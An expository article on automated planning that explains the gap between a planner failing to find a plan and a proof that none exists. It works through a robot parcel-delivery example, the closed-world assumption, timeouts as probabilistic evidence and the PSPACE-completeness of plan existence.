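# "No plan was found" and "no plan exists" in automated planning

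## Planning tasks, plans and search

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to work out a course of action before carrying it out. A planner is a program that takes a description of an initial situation, a goal and the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the field to about 1966 and to the need to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. It lists applications including freight transport, a NASA deep-space mission and video games.

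A search can also end without a plan. Suppose a robot must take a parcel from room A to room C. In one building, rooms A, B and C form a line, and a safety rule bars the parcel from B. Another building has the same rule, but also a detour from A to C through rooms D and E. The job is impossible in the first building and takes five actions in the second. A planner that considers only plans of up to four actions prints "no plan found" for both, so a user who sees only that message cannot tell whether the job is impossible or needs a longer plan. Such limits are common. Aiello and Georgievski give their students the pseudocode of a planner that has one, and its last line is "Return Failure (no plan found)".

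### What a planning task consists of

The line of three rooms without the rule about room B is a simple first example (variant 1). A planner needs a list of the facts that can be true or false. Seven are enough here: three for the room the robot is in, three for the room where the parcel lies on the floor, and one for the parcel being in the robot's gripper. A state makes each of these facts either true or false. It is usually written as the set of true facts, and any fact not in the set counts as false.

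An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can take place, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Picking up the parcel in A requires the robot to be in A and the parcel to be on the floor there. Afterwards the parcel is in the gripper instead. Moving from A to B requires only that the robot is in A, and it changes only the robot's position, so a parcel in the gripper moves with the robot. Variant 1 has ten actions: four moves (two doorways, each in both directions), three pick-ups and three drops.

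Aiello and Georgievski put this into a formula. A planning task is a tuple ⟨F, O, I, G⟩, where F is the set of facts, O the set of actions, I ⊆ F the initial state and G ⊆ F the goal. Each action o comes with three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(o), the facts add(o) that it makes true and the facts del(o) that it makes false. The action is applicable in a state s if pre(o) ⊆ s, and it then leads to the state

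s′ = (s ∪ add(o)) ∖ del(o).

A goal usually specifies only part of a state. In the robot example, G contains only the fact that the parcel is in C, so variant 1 has three goal states, one for each room the robot could end in.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state, where each action is applicable in the state in which it is taken. When the robot and the parcel both start in A, the shortest plan for variant 1 has four steps: pick up the parcel, move to B, move to C, and drop the parcel.

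These definitions belong to classical planning, which makes strong assumptions: the number of states is finite, the initial state is completely known, an action has exactly one outcome in any given state, and nothing changes except through the listed actions. "No plan exists" therefore means that none exists for the task as written. Getting the parcel to C might still be possible in reality, for example if a colleague carries it there or if the modeller forgot a doorway.

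A task is solvable if it has a plan and unsolvable if it has none. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) uses the same definition, which makes solvability a property of the task, regardless of whether any planner has found a plan. Solvable tasks often have many plans. Variant 1 has infinitely many, because the robot can walk to B and back any number of times before it picks up the parcel. A plan is also easy to check by executing its steps in the model, whereas a certificate that no plan exists can be exponentially long in the worst case, as *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) points out.

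### The state space

The state space of a task is a directed graph. Each state is a node, and an arrow runs from s to s′ if some applicable action turns s into s′. A plan is a path from the initial state to a goal state. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes a planner that won a track of the 2004 International Planning Competition. It uses the state space to define the planning problem, which is to compute a path from the initial state to a goal state "or prove that none exists". By this definition, reporting only that no plan was found does not solve the problem.

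Variant 1 has a small state space. Its seven facts can form 2⁷ = 128 sets, but most of these are impossible, such as those that put the robot in two rooms at once. Fast Downward excludes many of the impossible sets by translating groups of facts into variables with several values. In the example, one variable gives the robot's position (A, B or C) and another gives the parcel's (A, B, C or gripper), so there are 3 × 4 = 12 states.

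That quickly becomes impossible as tasks grow. If the gripper could hold any number of parcels, each extra parcel would multiply the number of states by four, and ten parcels would give 3 × 4¹⁰ states, just over three million. The number of actions also grows. Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million possible loading actions for a freight company with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations. A planner for tasks of this size works from the compact description and generates states as it needs them, so it may have generated only a small part of the graph when it stops.

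The most common names for the compact description are STRIPS and PDDL. STRIPS was originally a program, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which planned for a robot named Shakey. The program represented each state as a collection of logical formulas and used a theorem prover to work with them (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971). Later researchers simplified the representation to plain facts, and "STRIPS" now usually refers to the notation with preconditions, add lists and delete lists.

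PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard file format. Drew McDermott and colleagues developed it in 1998 so that planners could compete on the same tasks. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025) explains that a PDDL description usually has two files: a domain file with the kinds of facts and actions, and a task file with the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. For the robot, the domain file would describe moving, picking up and dropping in general terms, and the task file would list the rooms and the doorways between them. The two buildings from the beginning could share a domain file. The possible and impossible jobs would then differ only in a few lines about rooms D and E in the task file.

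### Searching forward from the initial state

Most planners today search the state space, and many, including Fast Downward, search forward from the initial state. *General Forward Search* (LaValle, 2020) gives a template that covers most such methods. The template keeps a list of states still to expand and a record of states already seen, and runs as follows.

1. Put the initial state on the list and in the record.
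2. Take a state off the list. If it is a goal state, stop and report success.
3. Otherwise expand it: apply every applicable action, and add each resulting state that is not yet in the record to both the record and the list.
4. Go back to step 2. If the list is empty, stop and report failure.

For each new state, the program stores the action that produced it and the state it came from. At the end, it recovers the plan by tracing these links back to the start.

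Without a record of the states it has already reached, a search can run forever, even on a finite graph, as LaValle notes. The robot can walk from A to B and back again, and a program that treated each return to A as a new state would never empty its list. The record uses memory, and the program needs time to compare each new state with the old ones.

Suppose we run breadth-first search, which always expands the state that has waited longest, on variant 1. At the start, everything is in A, and the robot can move to B or pick up the parcel, which gives two new states. The second round adds the robot in C without the parcel and the robot in B with it. The third round adds the robot in C with the parcel, and the robot in B with the parcel on the floor beside it. Counting the start, there are seven states within three steps, and the search expands all seven before it takes the goal state off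 the list.

A heuristic can shorten the search. It is a function h that assigns to each state s an estimate h(s) of the cost of reaching the goal from s. The estimate is a non-negative number or infinity, where infinity means that, according to the estimate, no goal state is reachable from s. For the robot, one could count the moves between the parcel and C, then add one for the drop if the parcel is in the gripper, or two (pick-up and drop) if it lies on the floor anywhere other than C. The initial state gets 2 + 2 = 4. Greedy best-first search always expands the state with the lowest estimate. After the first expansion, the options are a robot in B without the parcel (4) and a robot in A with the parcel in its gripper (3), so the search expands the second. It then expands the states with the parcel in the gripper in B (2) and in C (1), and reaches the goal after four expansions instead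 of seven.

The order of expansion determines how soon a search finds a plan, but doesn't by itself determine what a failure means. In LaValle's template, the list runs empty only after the search has explored every state reachable from the initial state. A planner that discards some states or stops at a limit can report failure much earlier.

### Three variants of the parcel task

Variant 2 keeps the line of rooms and adds a safety constraint: the parcel may never be in B, whether on the floor or in the gripper. The robot may still enter B without the parcel. One way to encode this is to add a precondition that the gripper must be empty when the robot moves into B. Four of the twelve states break the constraint, three with the parcel on the floor of B and one with the robot holding it there, which leaves eight.

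Variant 3 has the same constraint and adds the detour A-D-E-C. The robot can now be in five places and the parcel in six, which makes 30 states, and the constraint rules out six of them. The shortest plan is to pick up the parcel, move to D, then E, then C, and drop it.

| Variant | Rooms | Constraint on the parcel | Permitted states | Shortest plan | Search limited to four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
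| 1 | A-B-C | none | 12 | 4 steps | finds the plan |
| 2 | A-B-C | never in B | 8 | none exists | no plan found |
| 3 | A-B-C and A-D-E-C | never in B | 24 | 5 steps | no plan found |

The four-step search fails on variant 2 because the only way to deliver the parcel along the line in four steps is to pick up, move, move and drop, and the second step takes the parcel into B. On variant 3, any delivery takes at least five steps, because it needs a pick-up, at least three moves with the parcel, and a drop. When the search hits its limit on this variant, it has reached 13 of the 24 permitted states. In one of them the robot is in C holding the parcel, one drop short of the goal.

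In both cases, the search has established that no plan of four steps or fewer exists. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) calls a task "unsolvable under a cost bound" if it has no plan cheaper than the bound. If every action costs 1, a task is unsolvable under a bound of 5 exactly when it has no plan of four steps or fewer.

The heuristic from variant 1 does not separate the two tasks either. It ignores the constraint and gives the initial state a value of 4 in both, although the shortest plan in variant 3 has five steps and variant 2 has no plan. If the user raises the limit to five steps, the planner finds the detour in variant 3 but again finds nothing in variant 2. It will also find nothing in variant 2 at any higher limit, but knowing that in advance requires an argument that covers plans of every length.

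## What a report of no plan can mean

When a planner stops without a plan, the message it prints can stand for any of five claims:

1. The search hit a time or memory limit.
2. The search ran out of states to expand, but it may have skipped a plan on the way.
3. No plan exists within a given length or cost.
4. No plan exists for the task as written.
5. Nothing the agent could do in the world would reach the goal.

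Hitting a limit and running out of states are events in a program's run. Whether a plan exists, with or without a bound, is a fact about the planning task. The user usually wants to know whether the robot can get the parcel to room C, which is a fact about the building.

### The claims on the parcel task

A planner with only enough memory to expand three states stops at its limit on variant 2, the impossible delivery, and on variant 3, which has the detour through D and E. It also stops at its limit on variant 1, where even greedy best-first search needs four expansions. Hitting the limit therefore does not show whether a delivery is possible.

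A search can also run out of states too early. Suppose that, to save time, the planner keeps a new state only if its heuristic estimate is lower than that of the state it came from. With the heuristic from the previous section, the initial state has an estimate of 4. Picking up the parcel lowers it to 3, so the planner keeps that state. Walking away without the parcel leaves the estimate at 4, so the planner discards those states. The robot may not enter B while it holds the parcel. In variant 3 it could go to D instead, but D is two moves from C, just as A is, so the estimate stays at 3 and the planner discards that state too. On both tasks the list is empty after two expansions, even though variant 3 has a plan and the discarded state at D is the one reached by the second step of the shortest plan.

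A search that discards nothing does distinguish the two tasks. In variant 2 it reaches four states: the robot can stand in A, B or C while the parcel lies in A, or it can hold the parcel in A. None of these is a goal state, and every action available in them leads to another of the four, so no plan of any length exists. In variant 3 the same search finds the detour.

| Claim | Variant 2 | Variant 3 |
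|---|---|---|
| 1. The search hit its limit of three expansions | true | true |
| 2. The search that discards states ran out of them | true | true |
| 3. No plan of four steps or fewer exists | true | true |
| 4. No plan exists for the task as written | true | false |
| 5. The robot cannot deliver the parcel in the building | depends on the building | false if the model is right |

### Which claims imply which

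If no plan exists for the task as written, then none exists within any bound. The absence of a plan within a bound proves that no plan exists at all only when the bound is large enough. A shortest plan never passes through the same state twice, because cutting out the loop would give a shorter plan. Variant 2 has eight permitted states, so if it had a plan, it would have one of at most seven steps. Ruling out every plan of up to seven steps would therefore prove the task unsolvable.

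A timeout implies neither, but a search that times out can still rule out short plans. If a breadth-first search has tested every state within four steps of the start when time runs out, no plan of four steps or fewer exists. The user can draw that conclusion only if the program reports how far the search got.

An exhausted search that may have skipped plans doesn't even give a bound, because a state it discarded could have been one step from the goal. Concluding that no plan exists requires a separate argument that, if the task has any plans, the search keeps at least one.

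A Fast Downward user described running into this problem in a forum thread, *Newbe question about searches*. In a run that combined many searches, several ended with the message "Completely explored state space -- no solution!", although others found plans, the best with 112 steps. The user sensibly guessed that the message applied only to the algorithm and options of the search that printed it.

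*SAP Speaks PDDL* (Hoffmann, Weber and Kraft, 2014) provides unusually large-scale evidence on how often an exhausted search of this kind misses a plan. The researchers generated 548,987 planning tasks from the software company SAP's model of how business objects, such as customer quotes and purchase orders, change status. Their planner considered only the actions that its heuristic marked as promising. It found plans for 80.48% of the tasks, ran out of states to search on 17.12%, and ran out of time or memory on 2.4%.

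They then reran the failed tasks without this restriction, with three times the time and memory, and with only the actions relevant to the object in question. Of the tasks on which the first search had run out of states, the second run proved 52.52% unsolvable and found plans for 0.05% (43 tasks). It ran out of time or memory on the other 47.43%.

Where the second run gave an answer, the first search had almost never missed a plan. But almost half the tasks got no answer because their search spaces were too large to exhaust, and those are also the tasks where a plan would be easiest to miss. The figures also come from an unusual kind of planning, in which many actions have several possible outcomes and a plan may leave some of the bad outcomes unresolved. They don't give an error rate for classical planners.

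### From the model to the building

Suppose the robot works in the building with the detour, but the person who writes the model forgets rooms D and E. The resulting task is variant 2. The planner explores its four reachable states and proves that no plan exists. The proof is correct, and a program that checks it against the model will accept it. But the real robot, standing in A next to the door to D, could deliver the parcel in five actions.

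Leaving out rooms is only one way to get this result. The model might contain the whole detour but record the door between D and E as locked when it is open. Or the modeller might list D and E as rooms but forget the line that connects A to D. Missing facts count as false, so forgetting a doorway has the same effect as stating that there is a wall.

The SAP application has examples of both an omitted action and an omitted fact. For 33 of the 404 kinds of business object, Hoffmann and colleagues found that no action in the model could produce any status value that did not already hold at the start, because procedures outside the model set those values. A planner could correctly prove that such a value is unreachable in the model, even though the company's software has a procedure for setting it. In their prototype for business users, the user chose the initial status values from drop-down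 menus. If the user left a value out, the planner treated every precondition on it as false until some action set it, which could make an ordinary process impossible to plan.

A model can also allow moves that are impossible in reality. If builders have bricked up the doorway between D and E and nobody has updated the model, a plan exists for the task but the robot can't carry it out. So "no plan exists for the task" and "nothing the robot can do will work" don't imply each other unless the model is accurate.

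The model doesn't have to be accurate in every respect, however. For a proof of impossibility to apply to the real building, the model must include every way the robot could actually deliver the parcel. The proof still applies if the model also allows things the robot can't do. For example, a model that ignores the battery lets the robot drive forever. If the task has no plan even then, adding the battery's limits can't create one.

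Hoffmann and colleagues use the same reasoning inside their planner. To test whether the goal is unreachable from a state, the planner assumes that it can choose the outcome of every uncertain action. If the goal is unreachable even under that assumption, it is unreachable in the original task. A modeller who mainly wants to establish that something is impossible can likewise include any action that is in doubt, but the model may then have plans that fail in practice.

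People who know the building need to judge whether the model has left something out. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) lists the ways a user's understanding of a task may differ from the planner's model: which actions exist, their preconditions and effects, which objects exist, their properties, the goal, and the constraints a plan must satisfy. The list also works as a checklist when a proof that no plan exists is surprising.

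An unexpected report that a problem is unsolvable can point to a mistake in the model. A Linköping University course page discusses cases where the planner ITSAT immediately detects, without searching, that a problem is unsolvable. It tells students that the most likely cause is a mistake in their own description of the domain or problem. Likewise, if people carry parcels from A to C every day and a planner proves that it can't be done, the model is probably wrong.

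Users should be able to see what the proof depends on. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) includes "Why can't you do that?" among the questions that a planning system should be able to answer. The paper points to model checking, a technique for verifying hardware and software, which can prove that no plan exists by showing that the goal is false in every reachable state. But it adds that such a proof is not yet an explanation, and that it is very hard to turn an exhaustive search into a short, clear argument. For the parcel, there is a short argument: the only way out of A leads to B, and the parcel may not enter B. A user who knows the building can see from this argument that the model omits A's other door.

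### Negation as failure and the closed-world assumption

Logicians and database researchers were already studying the step from "not found" to "none exists" in the 1970s. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) gives the example of an airline database with no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse. We conclude that the flight doesn't connect the two cities, but ordinary logic does not permit this conclusion, because a missing entry leaves the question open. The conclusion needs an extra premise, that a positive fact is false if it does not follow from the database. Reiter called this premise the closed-world assumption.

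The assumption saves a great deal of writing, since most domains have far more false facts than true ones. Reiter states explicitly that using it requires the database to contain total knowledge of the domain. An airline can reasonably claim to know all its flights, but someone who has sketched a building from memory can't claim to know all its doorways.

The closed-world assumption can also lead to contradictions. Suppose a database contains only the statement "the parcel is in A or in C". It doesn't follow from this that the parcel is in A, or that it is in C, so the assumption makes both claims false, which contradicts the original statement. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a consistent database of Horn clauses, which are statements that contain no choice between several positive facts. The initial state of a classical planning task is a plain list of facts, so the assumption can't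 lead to a contradiction there, though the list may still be incomplete.

Keith Clark studied the same problem in logic programming, where a program consists of facts and rules, and running it means trying to prove a query from them. In *Negation as Failure* (1978), he described a system that may infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. He showed that this inference is justified if the program is given a stronger reading, which he called the completed database. For the rule "the parcel can reach C if it can reach E", this reading treats the ways of reaching C that the program lists as the only ones, so "if" becomes "if and only if".

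Clark showed that negation as failure derives only what follows from the completed database. In *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, Jaffar and colleagues (1983) proved the converse for Horn clause programs. If the completed program implies that a basic fact is false, the attempt to prove that fact fails after finitely many steps. The survey *Logic Programming and Negation* warns that, outside this class, simply adding the failure rule to the standard proof method gives unsound reasoning, and that the completion of a program can be inconsistent.

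For planning, this work suggests two separate conditions. The first is that the search for a plan must have tried every possibility or ruled it out by argument. A search that stopped at a time limit or may have skipped plans does not meet this condition, just as Clark's rule does not apply to an interrupted proof attempt. If the first condition holds, no plan exists for the task as written. Any conclusion about the building also requires the second, Reiter's condition that the description has no relevant gaps.

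Those gaps can concern objects as well as facts. *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) separates the closed-world assumption from the domain closure assumption, which is that the only individuals that exist are those in the database. A model breaks domain closure if it leaves out rooms D and E, and breaks the closed-world assumption if it lists them but omits the doorway from A to D. The distinction helps when looking for errors, because checking every doorway between the listed rooms won't reveal a missing room.

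A description may also be complete in some parts and not in others. *On the Local Closed-World Assumption of Data-Sources*, by Cortés-Calabuig, Denecker and colleagues, deals with data sources that are complete for only part of their subject. If a caretaker has surveyed every doorway on the ground floor but none upstairs, a missing entry means "no doorway" on the ground floor and "unknown" upstairs. A proof that no route exists then rules out only routes that stay on the ground floor.

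### A timeout as evidence

A user whose planner has timed out still has to decide what to do next, and may have no proof to go on. It would be a mistake to treat the timeout as worthless. If a planner nearly always finds a plan when there is one, its failure is a good reason to suspect that there is none. Bayes' rule shows how good. Write U for "the task is unsolvable", S for "the task is solvable" and T for "the planner timed out". Then

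P(U | T) = P(T | U) · P(U) / [P(T | U) · P(U) + P(T | S) · P(S)].

Suppose that before the run the user gives the task a 50% chance of being solvable, and that the planner finds a plan in time for 90% of solvable tasks, so P(T | S) = 0.1. Suppose also that the planner cannot prove unsolvability, so it always times out on unsolvable tasks and P(T | U) = 1. After a timeout, the probability that the task is unsolvable is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91, which is high enough for many everyday decisions.

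Now suppose the planner prints the same message but finds a plan for only 30% of the solvable tasks of this kind. The probability that no plan exists is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.35), or about 0.59, only slightly above the user's initial estimate of 0.5.

The probability that no plan exists also depends on how many requests are solvable. In a warehouse designed for deliveries, 95% of requests might be solvable. With the 90% planner, a timeout raises the probability of unsolvability from 0.05 to only about 0.34. In other settings, a user has less reason to expect a plan. *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency* gives the examples of error recovery and old industrial plants that have changed over the years without anyone making sure that a solution always exists.

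A timeout is weaker evidence of unsolvability when the planner can also prove unsolvability. Suppose a planner proves 60% of unsolvable tasks unsolvable within the time limit, so that P(T | U) = 0.4. With a prior of 0.5 and a 90% rate of finding plans for solvable tasks, the probability that a task is unsolvable after a timeout is 0.8, compared with 0.91 for a planner that cannot prove unsolvability. If the planner finds plans for only 30% of solvable tasks, the probability is about 0.36, which is lower than the prior. The timeout is then evidence that a plan exists, because the planner times out on 70% of solvable tasks but only 40% of unsolvable ones.

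So the argument for trusting a timeout depends mostly on how often the planner finds a plan when one exists. There are good reasons to doubt that a rate measured on a benchmark, the obvious source, carries over to a new task. In *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, Howe and Dahlman (2011) tested 13 planners from around 2000. For nine of the planners, they compared results on the problems that the developers had used while building the planner with results on all the others. Eight of the nine did significantly better on their development problems. Leaving out timeouts, two of the planners solved about 85% of their development problems and 26% of the rest, a gap close to that between the 90% and the 30% in the calculation above.

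Even the wording of a task can affect whether a planner finds a plan. Howe and Dahlman shuffled the order of the actions and preconditions in a set of competition problems, without changing the tasks logically. Two of the planners solved some versions but not others for 167 of 410 problems. Their success rate on a given task therefore depends on which versions are tested. Shuffling the description and running the planner again is an easy check after a failure.

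A benchmark rate may also be too high because people often learn that a task is solvable when some planner solves it. In the first round of the 1998 planning competition, the planners left 52 of the 140 problems unsolved. A planner that solved 79 of the other 88 would have a success rate of 90% on the problems known to have plans. But if the 52 unsolved problems also had plans, its true rate would be 56%. With a prior of 0.5, the probability that no plan exists after a timeout would then be 0.70 instead of 0.91.

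A success rate for the particular task would be better than an average. *Analyzing Search Topology Without Running Any Search* (2014) tests TorchLight, a tool that examines a task in advance for signs that the heuristic will guide the search well. One simple search method solved 60.69% of the test tasks overall, but only 34.07% of those on which the tool's analysis never succeeded. If these are the rates on solvable tasks, and the odds that a plan exists start out even, a timeout raises the probability that no plan exists to 0.72 for an average task and 0.60 for one from the difficult group.

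A planner's behaviour early in a run may also help predict how long the run will take. In *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems*, Horvitz, Ruan and colleagues (2013) built statistical models that make this kind of prediction for constraint satisfaction solvers. A planner would need models trained on its own runs.

If a planner has found no plan after ten minutes, the speed of past successes is a good reason to stop waiting, but much weaker evidence that no plan exists. In the SAP study, all but six of the 441,884 plans took less than half a second to find. Howe and Dahlman found that few runs ended in the second half of their 30-minute limit, and concluded that stopping after 15 minutes would have made no significant difference. Such success times include only the plans that the planners found, so a solvable task that is far too large for a planner does not affect the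 average.

For the same reason, a second timeout usually adds less evidence that no plan exists than the first. If two planners each found 90% of existing plans and their failures were independent, two timeouts would raise the probability of unsolvability from 0.5 to 0.99. But a task that is too large for one planner is often too large for another. In the SAP study, the planner ran out of time or memory on about 13,000 tasks in the first run. It did so again on all of them in the second run, which used a different configuration and three times the resources.

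## How hard it is to decide whether a plan exists

For classical planning, a program can always determine correctly whether a plan exists, because a task has finitely many states and a search that discards none of them eventually finishes. No one has proved whether a program could also do this quickly on every task, but most complexity theorists expect that none can. For some richer planning languages, no program can give a correct answer on every task, however long it runs.

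### Time, memory and PSPACE

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to answer a question grows with the question's length. Here the question is whether a task has a plan, and its length n is the length of the task's description. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

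The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some program can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. For example, it may be hard to tell whether a huge sudoku has a solution, but checking a completed grid is easy.

PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Such a program can run for far more than polynomial time, because it can reuse its memory. For example, a lock with 100 on-off switches has 2¹⁰⁰ settings, but a program that tries them all needs only 100 bits to keep track of the current one. In the same way, a program can try every possible short proof in turn, so every question in NP is also in PSPACE. The lecture slides *B6. Computational Complexity of Planning* (Helmert and Röger, 2024) prove that P lies inside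 NP and NP inside PSPACE, but nobody has proved that the three classes differ.

A question is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and a program can translate every other PSPACE question into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one PSPACE-complete question would therefore give a fast method for every question in PSPACE.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that plan existence is PSPACE-complete. "Propositional" means that the task consists of plain facts, like the seven in the parcel example. His version of STRIPS also lets an action or a goal require that a fact be false. He proved the result by showing that polynomial memory is enough to decide whether a plan exists, and that every other question in PSPACE can be translated into a planning task.

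### Why polynomial memory is enough

A task with n facts has at most 2ⁿ states, so a shortest plan, which never repeats a state, has at most 2ⁿ − 1 steps. Breadth-first search could find it, but its record of visited states might grow to 2ⁿ entries. Bylander's proof uses a method that needs no such record to test whether some sequence of at most N actions leads from state s to state t.

1. If N is 1, check whether s and t are the same state or a single action turns s into t.
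2. If N is larger, go through all states m, one at a time, as possible midpoints. For each, test whether m is reachable from s in half of N steps, and t from m in the other half.
3. Answer yes if both tests succeed for some m, and no if they succeed for none.

On variant 1 of the parcel task, with N = 4, the method eventually tries the midpoint where the robot is in B with the parcel in its gripper. The robot can reach that state in two steps, by picking up the parcel and moving, and can complete the delivery in two more, by moving again and dropping the parcel. If a task has several goal states, the program tests each one as t.

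After testing the first half, the program erases its work and reuses the same memory for the second half. At any moment it stores only one start, one end, one midpoint and one step limit for each level of halving. The step limit starts at N = 2ⁿ, so there are n levels. Each level takes a few times n bits, so the total is a small multiple of n² bits. With 40 facts, that is about 800 bytes. A record of all 2⁴⁰ states would take about 5.5 terabytes at five bytes per state.

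This method saves memory but takes far more time. Each level may try 2ⁿ midpoints and make two tests for each, so a problem with 40 facts may need as many as 2¹⁶⁴⁰ one-step checks. The program is impractical, but it proves that deciding whether a plan exists doesn't require much memory.

The halving method is the idea behind a general theorem that Savitch published in 1970. Helmert and Röger (2025) use the theorem directly in *B7. Computational Complexity of Planning*. They describe a program that guesses one action after another and stores only the current state and the remaining budget. By Savitch's theorem, an ordinary program can replace the guesses with systematic checking and still use only polynomial memory.

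### Why every PSPACE question translates into planning

The other half of the proof turns a computer with limited memory into a planning task. The computer is a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A rule might be "in internal state q, if the cell contains 1, write 0, move right and switch to state r". The machine answers yes by entering a particular accepting state.

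If the machine uses only a limited number of cells, facts can describe its whole situation. Helmert and Röger use one fact for each internal state, one for each position of the head, and one for each combination of a cell and a symbol. They create one action for each combination of a rule and a cell. For the rule above and cell 3, the action requires three facts to be true: the machine is in state q, the head is at cell 3, and cell 3 contains 1. The action deletes these facts and adds three new ones: the machine is in state r, the head is at cell 4, and cell 3 contains 0. The initial state describes the machine at the start of its run, and the goal is to reach the accepting state.

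Every plan for this task is a step-by-step record of the machine accepting, so if the machine never accepts, no plan exists. The translation also stays small. A machine with 10 internal states, 3 symbols and 100 cells has about 5 × 10⁵⁰ possible configurations, but its translation needs only 410 facts and at most 3,000 actions.

A planner that could decide in polynomial time whether any given task has a plan could therefore answer every PSPACE question in polynomial time, and P would equal PSPACE. Helmert and Röger also conclude that, unless NP = PSPACE, no polynomial translation can turn plan existence into a question in NP. The best-known question in NP is SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. Many planners do use SAT solvers, but Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) point out in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal* that either the formula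 encodes a different question, such as whether a plan of limited length exists, or the translation is not polynomial.

### Which restricted forms are easier

One might hope that the hard tasks need complicated actions. Bylander found that very simple ones are enough.

| Restriction on the actions | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| At most two preconditions, both positive, and two effects | PSPACE-complete |
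| One effect, any number of preconditions | PSPACE-complete |
| One precondition, any number of effects | PSPACE-complete |
| No action makes a fact false | NP-complete |
| No action makes a fact false or requires one to be false | polynomial time |
| One effect, and no action requires a fact to be false | polynomial time |
| One precondition, and a fixed number of goal facts | polynomial time |
| No preconditions | polynomial time |

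The actions in variant 1 of the parcel task satisfy the restriction in the top row. Picking up the parcel in A, for example, requires two facts and changes two. Even a language that allows only actions this small can express PSPACE-complete problems.

If no action makes a fact false, the set of true facts can only grow, so a shortest plan has at most as many steps as there are facts. Deciding whether a plan exists is then in NP, but it is still hard because one action can block another. Bylander shows this by translating SAT into planning. For each variable x in a formula, one action adds the fact "x is true" and another adds "x is false", and each requires that the other fact be absent. The planner must choose one of the two actions for every variable and can't undo the choice.

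Without such negative preconditions, adding a fact never blocks an action. A program can apply every applicable action until no new fact appears. If a goal fact is still missing, no plan exists.

The row with one effect and only positive preconditions includes a slightly modified blocks world, a classic test domain in which a robot arm restacks blocks. Bylander shows that any plan in this class can be rearranged so that the actions that make facts true all come first. In the blocks world, this means taking every stack apart and then building the goal stacks.

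A program can quickly determine whether a blocks task has no plan at all, but may need far longer to determine whether it has no plan within a given number of moves. This is because finding the shortest way to restack blocks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

The case where actions have one precondition and one effect is still open. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, report that plan existence is NP-hard in this case, but nobody knows whether it is in NP. It would be if every solvable task of this kind had a plan of polynomial length. Edelkamp and colleagues used a SAT solver to find how long a shortest plan can get when there are few facts. The maximum is 29 actions for five facts and 39 for six, while the number of states would allow 31 and 63. With two preconditions instead of one, plan existence is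 PSPACE-complete, which disproved a conjecture by Bylander.

### A plan with a trillion steps

Actions with more preconditions can force a plan through every state. For example, n facts can represent the digits of a binary number, with 1 for true and 0 for false. All digits start at 0, and the goal is to make them all 1. Each digit k has one action, which requires digit k to be 0 and every lower digit to be 1. The action sets digit k to 1 and the lower digits to 0.

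This is how a binary counter adds one. With three digits, the states run through

000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111,

which takes seven steps, using actions 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1 in that order. In every state before the last, exactly one action is applicable: the one for the lowest digit that is still 0. The planner has no choice to make, and the only way to the goal takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps. (If preconditions can require only true facts, the task needs a second fact for each digit, "digit k is 0", but the plan is the same.)

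For n = 40, the plan has 1,099,511,627,775 steps. A robot taking one action per second would need almost 35,000 years to carry it out, and a program simulating a million actions per second would need about 13 days to check it. Checking a plan is easy relative to the plan's length, but the plan may be enormously longer than the description of the task.

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle is a more familiar example. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* gives the length of its shortest solution for d disks as 2ᵈ − 1 moves. Here, too, one can quickly tell that a solution exists and how long it is. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995) use the puzzle in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* to show that computing the length of a plan can be far easier than producing the plan.

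Removing action 40 makes the counter unsolvable, because digit 40 starts at 0, the goal needs it to be 1, and no other action sets it to 1. That short argument proves that no plan exists, but a forward search with no other reasoning will still count through 2³⁹ states, about 550 billion, before it runs out of new states. The length of an exhaustive search is therefore a poor guide to the length of the shortest proof.

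### Is "no" harder to prove than "yes"?

In the worst case, proving a task unsolvable is as hard as proving it solvable, even though it means ruling out every possible sequence of actions instead of finding one plan.

The midpoint method always stops with a correct yes or no, so swapping its two answers gives a program that decides whether a task has no plan, using the same amount of memory. The same swap works for any question in PSPACE, a property called closure under complement. Deciding non-existence is therefore also PSPACE-complete. Reversing the answers to any PSPACE question gives another PSPACE question, which can be translated into a question of plan existence. The resulting task has no plan exactly when the answer to the original question is yes.

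For every planning task, a program can therefore construct in polynomial time a second task that has a plan exactly when the first has none. In principle, a planner that can only find plans could prove that the first task has no plan by finding a plan for the second. In practice the method is hopeless, because the second task would amount to simulating a program that decides whether the first has a plan, and the plan for this simulation could be extremely long.

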